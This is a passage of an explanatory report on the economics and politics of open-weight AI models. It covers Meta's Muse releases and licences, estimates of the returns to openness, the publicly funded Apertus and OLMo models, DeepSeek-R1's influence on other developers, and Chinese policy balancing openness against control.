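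By this time Meta was publishing weights again. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a single GPU, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark (Hugging Face (2026)). On the same day Zuckerberg argued in an essay that American open models should be the best in the world and that Washington should remove obstacles to them. Meta also promised to release Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Fortune (2026)).

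Meta kept that promise 66 days later. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October. The version released was Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time. It had extra safety training before release. By then Meta had a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, and a stronger model, Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder remains closed for security and performance reasons, according to Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work (Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

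| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama, Llama 2 | Published; Meta restricts use of Llama 2 |
| April and July 2024 | Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Published |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published, except for Behemoth |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published under Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published, with commercial limits |

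The licence limits on Muse Spark Open protect some revenue Meta could otherwise lose. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), a company that takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement before it deploys the model, and products that use it must carry the words "Built with Muse". The terms also cover derivatives and the model's output. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

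Meta now charges for its best model, Muse Wonder, and gives away an older one, Muse Spark Open. This fits the comparison of *B* with *R*, because customers will pay a premium for Muse Wonder but can get something like Muse Spark Open free from other companies. Lambert puts Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind Kimi K3, which are both open. Meta therefore gave up little revenue by publishing it, and doing so could still win back developers.

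### Estimating the returns to openness

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to infer from developers' behaviour whether the gains from openness arrive soon or later. In their two-stage model, the owner of each AI model first chooses how open to make it, and other developers then choose which one to build on. When more developers choose a model, its owner learns from their fine-tuning methods, data and bug reports, so its next model improves and attracts more developers.

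The data cover 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. Jamison and Yu measured adoption by the number of developers on Hugging Face who built on each model in a given month, and quality by a benchmark index from 0 to 1. For openness, they gave each model 0, 0.5 or 1 on six criteria (weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference) and averaged the scores.

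Openness attracted developers to weak models more than to strong ones. If *q* is a model's quality, the estimated effect of openness on the logarithm of its relative share of adoption is

6.453 − 14.923*q*.

Replacing a custom licence with a standard open-source one raises the openness score by 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.083. For a model of median quality (*q* = 0.169), that increase is associated with about 39 per cent more adoption relative to the developers who chose none of these models. The association falls to zero at *q* = 0.43, and for the best model in the sample (*q* = 0.575), the same change is associated with 16 per cent less adoption. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are too big for most people to run themselves, so permission to run them is less useful. The result may also reflect their measure of adoption, which counts people who build derivatives but misses those who use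 a large model through a host. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek's importance lay mainly in hosted use.

Across successive generations of the same owner's models, an additional 100 developers for one model was associated with a 0.05 increase in the quality of the next. This is large relative to the median quality of 0.169, but the estimate is based on only 62 pairs of models and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The association may also have another cause, since a company with good researchers will attract developers and improve its next model even if it learns nothing from those developers.

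The main result comes from the assumption that each owner makes its model more open until the last step costs as much as it brings in:

*Y* = *φX*₁ + *νX*₂.

*Y* is the cost of that last step, such as help to imitators. *X*₁ is the extra adoption the step brings now, and *φ* is the value of each adopter. *X*₂ is the improvement in the next model, and *ν* is what that improvement is worth. An owner that takes a step costing 10 and bringing in 4 at once must expect at least 6 more later. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the costs of openness, and conclude that owners mainly expect to gain in the long run. Only Qwen had an immediate return clearly above zero. Meta's was about a ninth as large as Qwen's and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

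The "less than half" estimate is fragile because Jamison and Yu had no direct data on costs. They first assumed that *φ* was 2.5 and estimated the costs that best explained the openness they observed. Then they held those costs fixed and estimated *φ* from the data, which gave 0.03, about an eightieth of the assumed value. They tried repeating both steps with the new *φ* until the assumed and estimated values agreed, but the calculation was unstable. Their equation also attributes whatever immediate adoption doesn't explain to future quality. If Meta released Llama partly to push down OpenAI's prices, the equation couldn't separate that motive from the others.

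The sample contains no closed models, and every model in it gets the top score for publishing its weights. The estimates therefore come from differences in licences, documentation and other such features among companies that had already decided to publish. They are only indirect evidence of why Meta published Llama, and hardly any evidence of why it closed Muse Spark.

Meta's own pricing raises a doubt about the feedback that the theory relies on. Customers of Meta's paid service can use Muse Spark 1.2 for $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, well below the normal rate, if they let Meta train on their inputs and outputs (Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*). Meta evidently values this data enough to offer a discount for it, and open weights alone do not supply it, since companies can run them without sending Meta anything. Meta still gets public derivatives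 and bug reports for free, but they are a smaller part of what users produce.

Still, Meta's history fits the general idea that it was investing in a future return. Zuckerberg's letter was about Meta's long-term independence, and the company changed course when its prospects changed. No customers hold contracts that would require a company to continue this kind of investment.

### How secure the supply is

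Meta could not take back the Llama models it had already published, even if it stopped publishing new ones. Between September 2025 and March 2026, when no Llama model was in OpenRouter's top ten, people downloaded Llama models another 152 million times, nearly a third of the total since November 2023. In February 2026, 11 per cent of new derivatives were still based on Llama. Anyone who depended on Llama kept the models they had but lost the prospect of a better version, which is a serious loss when models improve as quickly as they did in 2025.

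The main reply to worries about Meta is that other suppliers replaced it almost at once. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter reached 75.6 per cent in June 2025. By January 2026 it had fallen to 31.1 per cent, and Xiaomi had 27.2 per cent with a month-old model. Buyers on the platform never faced a shortage of free models. Most of Llama's users there had left well before Meta closed anything, so its decline is stronger evidence of competition from better models than of what happens when a supplier withdraws.

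Nearly all the replacements were Chinese, which did not suit everyone. Lambert observes that Western open models attract far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. Until October 2026, according to Lambert, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one. Buyers who would not use a Chinese model therefore had to accept a weaker open model or pay for a closed one.

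Having many suppliers gives users less security if those suppliers all face the same pressures. Nvidia and IBM can keep publishing as long as free models help them sell chips and consulting. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have no comparable business, although the Chinese state supports some developers, and RedMonk expects investors to ask harder questions about the benefit of giving weights away. As training becomes more expensive, every developer has more reason to charge. Moonshot AI has already attached stricter commercial terms to Kimi K3 than to K2. Users can probably count on somebody to publish a useful small model, but they can be much less sure that anyone will keep publishing models close to the best, because developers could charge the most for those.

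## Models paid for with public money: Apertus and OLMo

A company that publishes a model takes the benefits to users into account only if it gains from them too. A government can consider all of those benefits and pay for models through taxes rather than rely on voluntary contributions, so public funding is an obvious remedy for the underfunding of free models. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre built a model called Apertus. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, builds the OLMo models with money from the US government, Nvidia and a private foundation. Both are fully open, meaning that their developers publish the weights, the training code, and either the training data or the scripts to rebuild it.

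### The argument for public AI

In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue that open releases of AI models will not by themselves supply public goods in the technical sense, although open-source software has done so elsewhere. They want governments to pay for inference, fine-tuning and the collection of user feedback as well as training, and publicly accountable institutions to run the resulting models.

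Tan and colleagues start their argument from the cost of training, which is more than volunteers can raise. Meta, Alibaba and others have paid it for their own reasons, but Tan and colleagues reply that such companies can stop whenever they like, as Meta did for four months in 2026.

They also argue that "open source weights alone are inert" because most people cannot afford to run them. They compare the situation to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that readers must hire a guide. Even in that comparison, the books, like the weights, are still public goods. Inference is also often cheap, since many hosts compete to serve the same open model. But it remains rival even when public money pays for it. CSCS, the Swiss supercomputing centre, offers inference on Apertus to its own users and, through them, to Swiss academics. This helps people without a budget for tokens,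 but it is a rationed service and not a public good.

The point about feedback is stronger, as Meta's discount for customers who share their data suggests. People run open models on many different hosts and private machines, so developers seldom see what users ask or how they rate the answers. In September 2026 the Apertus team arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, called such feedback the one ingredient open models had lacked, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). The conversations stay encrypted. The arrangement supports Tan and colleagues' diagnosis but not entirely their remedy, since a private company supplied the missing data.

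Finally, they worry that hosts may disappear and that licences such as Llama's can be revoked. A standard open-source licence deals with most of this without public spending, because anyone can keep hosting the model. It doesn't guarantee a next version, but neither does public funding, since the funder can lose interest.

Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the internet and the physics laboratory CERN to answer the objection that public projects are slow and prone to capture by special interests. These are all successes, so they can't show how often such projects fail. Apertus and OLMo are closer tests because they are AI models built with public money.

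### Apertus

The Swiss institutions EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released Apertus on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Their launch announcement, *Apertus* (2025), describes the model as a building block for chatbots, translation systems and educational tools. At 16 bits per weight, the small version needs 16 GB of memory and the large one 140 GB.

Much of the public contribution was computing time granted by CSCS. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the main training run of the large version took about 6 million GPU-hours. They estimate that a team could realistically train it in 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, allowing for interruptions, which comes to about 8.8 million GPU-hours (4,096 × 90 × 24). At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the two totals come to about $12 million and $18 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

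Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of the tokens are not in English. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated collectors to stay away. The team applied the robots.txt instructions in force in January 2025 to older collections too, so if a site had recently opted out, they also removed its pages from copies made years before. To keep the model from reproducing its training data, they left some tokens out of the error calculation, which makes it hard for the model to learn a long passage word for word. This largely worked even for passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

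Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the finished model with others on standard tests (scores in per cent):

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths and coding | Cultural knowledge | Questions about Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 54.4 | 61.5 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 74.6 | 66.8 | 70.0 |

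Llama and Qwen outscored Apertus on every test in this comparison, including the one about Switzerland that the Apertus team wrote, even though Qwen2.5 was already a year old. Before fine-tuning, Apertus had the highest score of all the models on one multilingual test of common sense. The team notes that most of the other models, unlike Apertus, had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and improves maths and coding.

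Apertus's developers selected its training data carefully, but *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that the model still reproduced the biases of large commercial systems.

The partners released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, after training the small version on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion more. The new model accepts images, can reason before answering, and takes in up to 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, lets anyone chat with the small version without an account. It expects Apertus 2 within months. The team has also published 16 smaller models for cheaper hardware.

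ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) list some of Apertus's users. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a Basel news site, runs it in the newsroom to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Either could have run Llama or Qwen locally and kept its documents just as private. The case for Apertus is clearer for MeditronFO, an EPFL framework for building fully open medical models, because a medical model can't be fully open if its base model isn't.

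Schlag says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is sensible for a model with one-fortieth as many weights as Kimi K3, but it means Apertus can't replace the strongest free models if companies stop publishing them.

### OLMo and the value of training data

Public money pays for only part of OLMo. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation pledged $75 million over five years, or $15 million a year, to an open-model programme that Ai2 leads, and Nvidia pledged $77 million in money and equipment, according to Jon Peddie Research. Ai2's main backer is a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started the institute in 2014.

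Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. In December it added an improved version of the larger model, trained with 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs (Ai2, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Ai2 published the training data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive stages of training) along with the final weights.

With only the weights, a researcher can measure what a model does and examine the calculations inside it, but the weights don't show whether the model worked out an answer or had seen it in training. Someone who has the training data can search it for the answer. Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, used OLMo to study why models treat two equivalent statements of a fact differently, and traced the difference to how often the names involved appear in the training text. Outside researchers can't count those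 names in a closed dataset. Ai2 also provides OlmoTrace, a tool that links a model's output to passages in its training data.

Researchers can test each checkpoint to find out when an ability or a bias appeared, then look at the data the model was trained on just before. With the training code, they can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, change one thing and rerun the rest of the training. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes a set of models that Ai2 made for such experiments. These models begin reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so that other fine-tuning doesn't affect the results. Researchers can run reinforcement learning on Qwen too, but if its maths scores rise, they can't easily tell whether the model has learnt something new or is recovering something from training data they have never seen.

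Publishing the process can also save other developers money. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work sometimes accounts for 82 per cent of a training effort. In that case, a developer spends about $4.56 on experiments for each dollar spent on the final run (0.82 ÷ 0.18). A developer that publishes only weights keeps most of what it learnt from those experiments to itself. Publishing the process would save other teams less than the full $4.56, because their data and hardware differ and they would have to repeat some experiments anyway.

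Ai2's new computing cluster started running in May 2026, but by then the institute had lost many of the people who would have used it. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire, a Seattle news site, that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". By May at least ten former staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that Ai2's main foundation backer was replacing its annual funding with grants for individual proposals and would probably favour practical applications over building models. The foundation said that Ai2's mission had not changed.

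Ai2 has continued to publish, and in October 2026 it released new training code for mixture-of-experts models, which, like Kimi K3, use only some of their weights for each token. But the nine latest announcements on its news page, from August to November, include no new general-purpose language model. Several are about climate, satellite images, robots or medicine.

### Downloads as a measure of worth

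Lambert and Brand counted 14.8 million downloads of Ai2's models between August 2025 and March 2026, or about 1.9 million a month. That total is more than IBM's, about half of Nvidia's, and a very small fraction of Qwen's. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. In 2025, one version of Llama had 6 million downloads a month and one version of OLMo 2 had 29,000, a gap that Tan and colleagues treated that year as a sign of trouble.

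A public funder should care more about what users would have done without the model. If *v*ᵢ is the model's value to user *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the value of that user's best alternative, the model's contribution is the sum of *v*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ over all users. A million people who would have done equally well with Qwen add nothing to this sum. But if 500 researchers each complete a study worth $20,000 that they could not have done without OLMo's data, they add $10 million, even though they might account for only a few thousand downloads.

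Some benefits of this work are counted in other developers' download figures. Ai2 researchers coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Much of the later research on the method used Qwen, which raised Qwen's download count.

Language coverage is another benefit that download counts don't measure. *Lia Rumantscha*, an article in a Swiss media magazine, reported in October 2026 that Apertus had become clearly better at translating into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The Romansh language organisation says that its own translation system contributed to the improvement. The market for Romansh is tiny, so a company has little reason to pay for this work.

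Still, a low count should worry a funder whose purpose is broad public access. It also matters if the funder wants a backup in case companies withdraw, because people can fall back on a public model only if it does their work reasonably well.

### The ATOM Project's proposal

Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo until 2026 and co-wrote the download survey, has proposed a much larger effort. In his August 2025 Interconnects essay, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he called for at least one American laboratory that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading GPUs. The ATOM Project's website later changed this to "multiple labs". Each lab would need fifty to a few hundred people and would build models of 200 billion to over 600 billion weights, the size of the best open models in 2025, along with smaller ones for phones and ordinary computers. Lambert wanted results within 6 to 12 months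 and funding from companies, charities and government.

Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 GPUs would cost at least $100 million, according to press coverage quoted on Slashdot. If that covers one year, the price is $100 million ÷ (10,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.14 per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the year would cost $175 million, excluding staff pay. The NSF and Nvidia together give Ai2's programme about $30 million a year. Training the large Apertus model realistically takes about a tenth of the GPU-hours that Lambert's laboratory would have in a year.

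Lambert argues that dividing the same money among many small projects would fail, because none could train a leading model. But concentrating the money makes the programme riskier. Spending $100 million on chips does not stop Microsoft from hiring the people who know how to use them, and Ai2's experience suggests that a few departures can cripple a programme.

In 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) started a programme of open-weight models for science with Arcee AI, an American company. Arcee has already trained a 400-billion-weight model, so the department doesn't have to assemble its own training team. Universities, laboratories and companies can contribute data, tests and expertise, with new application deadlines expected every three months. Each contributor decides how others may handle its material, so the programme may publish much less of its data than Ai2 does.

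The objection that public laboratories would duplicate private work has become stronger since Lambert wrote. In August 2025 he described Meta as America's only competitor to five Chinese developers. By December 2026 four American companies, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, had all published model weights. Taxpayers now have less reason to fund another model of the same kind, and more reason to fund the data, code and checkpoints that these companies mostly do not release.

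It is harder to settle how large such a fully open model has to be. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert writes that OLMo was influential despite being far from the best models, and that many graduate students are building on it. That favours modest, steady funding. But he also thinks that openly published methods for the later stages of training are about as far behind as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing. If findings from a 32-billion-weight model stop applying to the systems people use, a low-budget programme will lose much of its scientific value, and a useful one will cost closer to what Lambert asked for.

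## How one release changed others' practice: DeepSeek-R1

OLMo influenced researchers although it was well behind the best models. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, was close to the best. Within months, several competitors that had kept their models closed were publishing weights too. R1 partly deserves the credit observers often give it for making open release normal, but some of the changes began before it and others had additional causes.

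### What counts as setting a norm

A release sets a norm if it leads other developers to change what they do and people then come to expect the new practice. But a practice can also spread without anyone setting an example. If chips are scarce, many companies will try to save on chips at the same time, whether or not they copy each other. So the fact that a practice became common after R1's release in January 2025 doesn't by itself show that R1 set a norm.

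R1 could have affected how developers build models (technical defaults), how they publish them (release and licensing habits), and what people expect them to charge and disclose. The evidence to look for is different in each case:

| Possible change | Evidence that R1 caused it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical defaults | Later models reuse R1's weights, outputs or published method, and their developers worked differently before | Several teams were already pursuing the same idea |
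| Release and licensing habits | Closed developers start publishing soon after R1 and give it as a reason | Scarce chips, government policy, earlier releases such as Llama |
| Expectations about price and disclosure | Rivals charge less or disclose more for comparable models, and buyers cite R1 when they ask for this | Cheaper hardware, subsidies, a change in which models people download |

Technical influence is the easiest to trace, because developers who adapt a model usually name it. Influence on companies' decisions to publish is harder to trace, because they decide in private and their later explanations may flatter them.

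### The January 2025 release

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI already sold reasoning models but did not show customers the full chain. R1 showed its full chain, so other developers could read the steps and train their own models on them.

DeepSeek also published a paper on its method. It started from V3, a model it already had, and used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding. The model tries each problem several times, and the training software compares the attempts. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, the software calculates

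*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all the rewards) ÷ (their standard deviation).

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and solves it 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. Older methods trained a second model to judge how well the first was doing. DeepSeek's method omits this second model, which saves memory and computing power.

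Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller "distilled" models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, made by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 on text written by R1. DeepSeek claimed that the 32-billion-weight model could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek's model takes up 16 GB and fits on a 24 GB gaming graphics card.

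DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. The distilled models based on Llama are also subject to Meta's terms. DeepSeek did not release the training data. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reports that companies that had relied on closed models began putting R1 directly into production.

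After DeepSeek-R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Many investors presumably feared that developers would need fewer chips. Yet the biggest American companies kept spending. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would invest at least $350 billion in 2025 and more than $400 billion in 2026. Investors were surprised partly because they had not been paying attention. Stanford HAI notes that keen analysts had followed DeepSeek's early work and that AI scientists already knew some of its methods.

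### R1's technical influence

Luong credits R1 with helping to popularise chain-of-thought reasoning and the mixture-of-experts design, which both existed before R1 and are now standard in leading models. The case for R1's influence is stronger for reasoning. Anyone could download the distilled models, see that small models had learnt to reason from R1's output, and repeat the process with a different small model. Hugging Face writes that many teams no longer needed to train a huge model from scratch to get strong reasoning.

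R1's share of the credit for the training method is harder to judge. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, and Ai2 had published on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. DeepSeek added a method and a strong finished model that other teams could compare with their own attempts.

The new defaults took hold mainly among developers of large models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face up to August 2025. Among the most downloaded models, the share of mixture-of-experts designs was seven times as large in 2025 as before, but still only 1.6 per cent. The median downloaded model had 406 million weights, too few to benefit much from such a design.

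### Closed developers that began to publish

Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the clearest case of a developer changing course. It published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models and other items in 2025, including its Ernie 4.5 series. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had openly argued against open source, but in February 2025 he told investors that Baidu had learnt from DeepSeek that publishing its best models could greatly help adoption. Both the timing and his stated reason point to R1. Baidu also had products to sell alongside free models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that Baidu makes its own AI chips and that open release can attract developers to its software.

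The evidence that R1 influenced Moonshot AI is more circumstantial. Hugging Face dates the company's move from mostly closed to open releases to between February and July 2025, and Kimi K2, released that summer, won the company wide attention. Observers called K2 "another DeepSeek moment", but the phrase describes the model's reception rather than why Moonshot AI published it, and the company had its own reasons to do so. Luong observes that popular open models help new companies attract staff, investors and customers, and Moonshot AI had raised about $500 million by the end of 2025. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that Chinese start-ups don't have enough chips to serve many users while training their next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can do the serving. R1 showed how much attention an open release could bring, but it did not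 create these incentives.

Other Chinese companies followed in different ways. Tencent first built DeepSeek's model into its consumer products, then released more of its own models from May 2025, mainly for images, video and 3D. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published some of its work, including a coding model and a set of test questions, but still competed mainly through its Doubao app, which had more than 100 million daily users by December. Both companies made eight to nine times as many releases on Hugging Face in 2025 as in 2024. Several companies known for their apps or devices, including Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, also began to train and release models. Hugging Face suggests that this became practical once they could get strong reasoning cheaply from open models.

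Some of the growth in Chinese open models can't be due to R1. Alibaba had been developing Qwen long before, and by Luong's count, based on Epoch AI's data, Chinese open models outnumbered Chinese closed ones as early as 2023. The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the number of American ones rose from 213 to 622. Hugging Face says that China's industry was still largely centred on closed models before R1. Both accounts can be true if most of the early open models served researchers and niche uses while companies kept their main products closed. In that case, Chinese developers were already publishing open models, and R1 mainly prompted more of the leading companies to publish ones that could compete with closed models.

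On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an online question session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open weights. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority. In August, OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models, its first since GPT-2, after testing how dangerous a hostile user could make them. Luong lists gpt-oss among the American responses to DeepSeek's success. The dates make that a reasonable inference, but Altman didn't give R1 as the reason in his remark, and OpenAI kept its strongest models closed.

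R1 may even have made Meta less open. Luong reports that Meta moved towards closed models partly out of concern that Chinese laboratories, especially DeepSeek, had used Llama to speed up their own work. It is hard to tell how much this concern mattered, since Meta also had commercial reasons to start charging.

### Licences and prices

R1's permissive licence had less effect than the decision to publish the model. By Luong's count, Chinese developers released more models without restrictions in 2025 than American developers did. But among the most popular models in Longpre and colleagues' data, those with licences that allow open use accounted for 55.1 per cent of downloads in 2025, slightly less than in earlier years. In 2026 Moonshot AI and Alibaba still published their largest models, but on stricter terms than R1's.

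Closed developers also did not cut their prices to the level of open models. In January 2026, a year after R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks, but a million tokens cost $1.20 with Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 with GPT-5.2. The price gap on OpenRouter was still wide in November. The low Chinese prices also have domestic causes. Luong notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software and that the government subsidises their use of models.

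### The Chinese state's part

Chinese governments supported open-source software and AI for years before R1. A national plan in 2017 encouraged open-source AI platforms, and in 2020 technology companies and state-affiliated bodies set up the OpenAtom Foundation to promote shared software. In August 2025, seven months after R1, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its AI+ Initiative. It sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government, and prioritises open-source development. This order of events suggests that the state created favourable conditions and later embraced R1's success, but did not plan the wave of releases.

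Public money helps developers. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, although their data centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. The government also pays part of what businesses spend on using models. Much of this money makes inference cheaper, so it supports free models indirectly.

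Luong argues that this policy works through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a company publishes a model, others adapt it and publish the results, and everyone can start the next project from a better base. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned Qwen on R1's output and published the result. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots run small adapted models. Their work generates data that is not on the internet, and developers use it to improve the next models. Because small models need few advanced chips, American export controls on those chips do little to slow the physical loop.

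Good evidence supports the digital loop, but its benefits do not stay in China. For example, the American company Deep Cogito built its Cogito v2.1 model by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3. Published weights give China a lasting lead only if Chinese companies learn more from them than foreign companies do.

The physical loop could give China a more exclusive advantage because factories can keep their data private, but that privacy also makes the data harder for developers to obtain. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong that used camera data to improve quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than $140,000 a year. This example doesn't show that the data reached anyone who trains general models, and a factory that runs open weights on its own machines need not send data to anybody. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has complained that China's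 high-quality data are "fragmented and scattered". Adoption is also lower than one might expect from the argument. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 per cent in the United States, though its Chinese data were less complete.

Hugging Face has a simpler explanation for why Chinese companies have behaved so similarly. They face the same chip shortage, cost pressures and regulators, so they reach similar strategies without coordinating. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adopted it out of necessity. If necessity is the main reason, the releases could become rarer once Chinese companies have enough chips to serve customers themselves.

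### Openness and control

Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Some published weights are public goods in the economist's sense, but AI in general is not, since Chinese companies also sell closed models and inference. AFP's *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang, who opened the Shanghai conference where China presented the plan, promoted open-source development and warned about security risks in the same speech.

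President Xi Jinping also paired openness with security and control at the following year's conference, on 17 July 2026. In the English version from the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago (2026), his first point was to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and his second was to make sure that AI is "secure and controllable".

Webster, writing a month after the speech, argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control, although some commentators took the speech's first point as a commitment to open weights. He notes that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the 2017 plan, whose drafters couldn't have had today's language models in mind. Chinese law on generative AI also requires equal emphasis on development and security. The government could stop a company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not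 consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They might judge a later, more capable model differently.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds. The strongest models need expensive hardware, developers train some political discipline into the weights, and anyone who tries to reach a large Chinese audience has to use platforms with identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a threat of cyber-attacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change them.

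Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a more deliberate strategy in which China gives away weights, sells the products around them and profits from the resulting dependence, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. Webster also thinks Qwen's users may bring business to Alibaba's cloud. But a buyer can run an MIT-licensed model on any company's machines, so free weights alone create less dependence than Huawei's network equipment does. The strategy works only if users also come to rely on Chinese cloud services, chips or future models.

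Reports of limits on overseas access support Webster's view that the policy is unsettled. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July, shortly before Xi's speech, that the commerce ministry had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to two unnamed sources, the talks covered both closed and more open models, and any limits might apply only to future models. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers of control: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced technology, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive models.

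On 16 October, China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover deploying models abroad if the models contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or paid APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This distinction makes sense if the aim is control, since nobody can recall published weights. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already public would be exempt, so officials would have to act before a developer publishes. One stated aim is to stop people using AI to write malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

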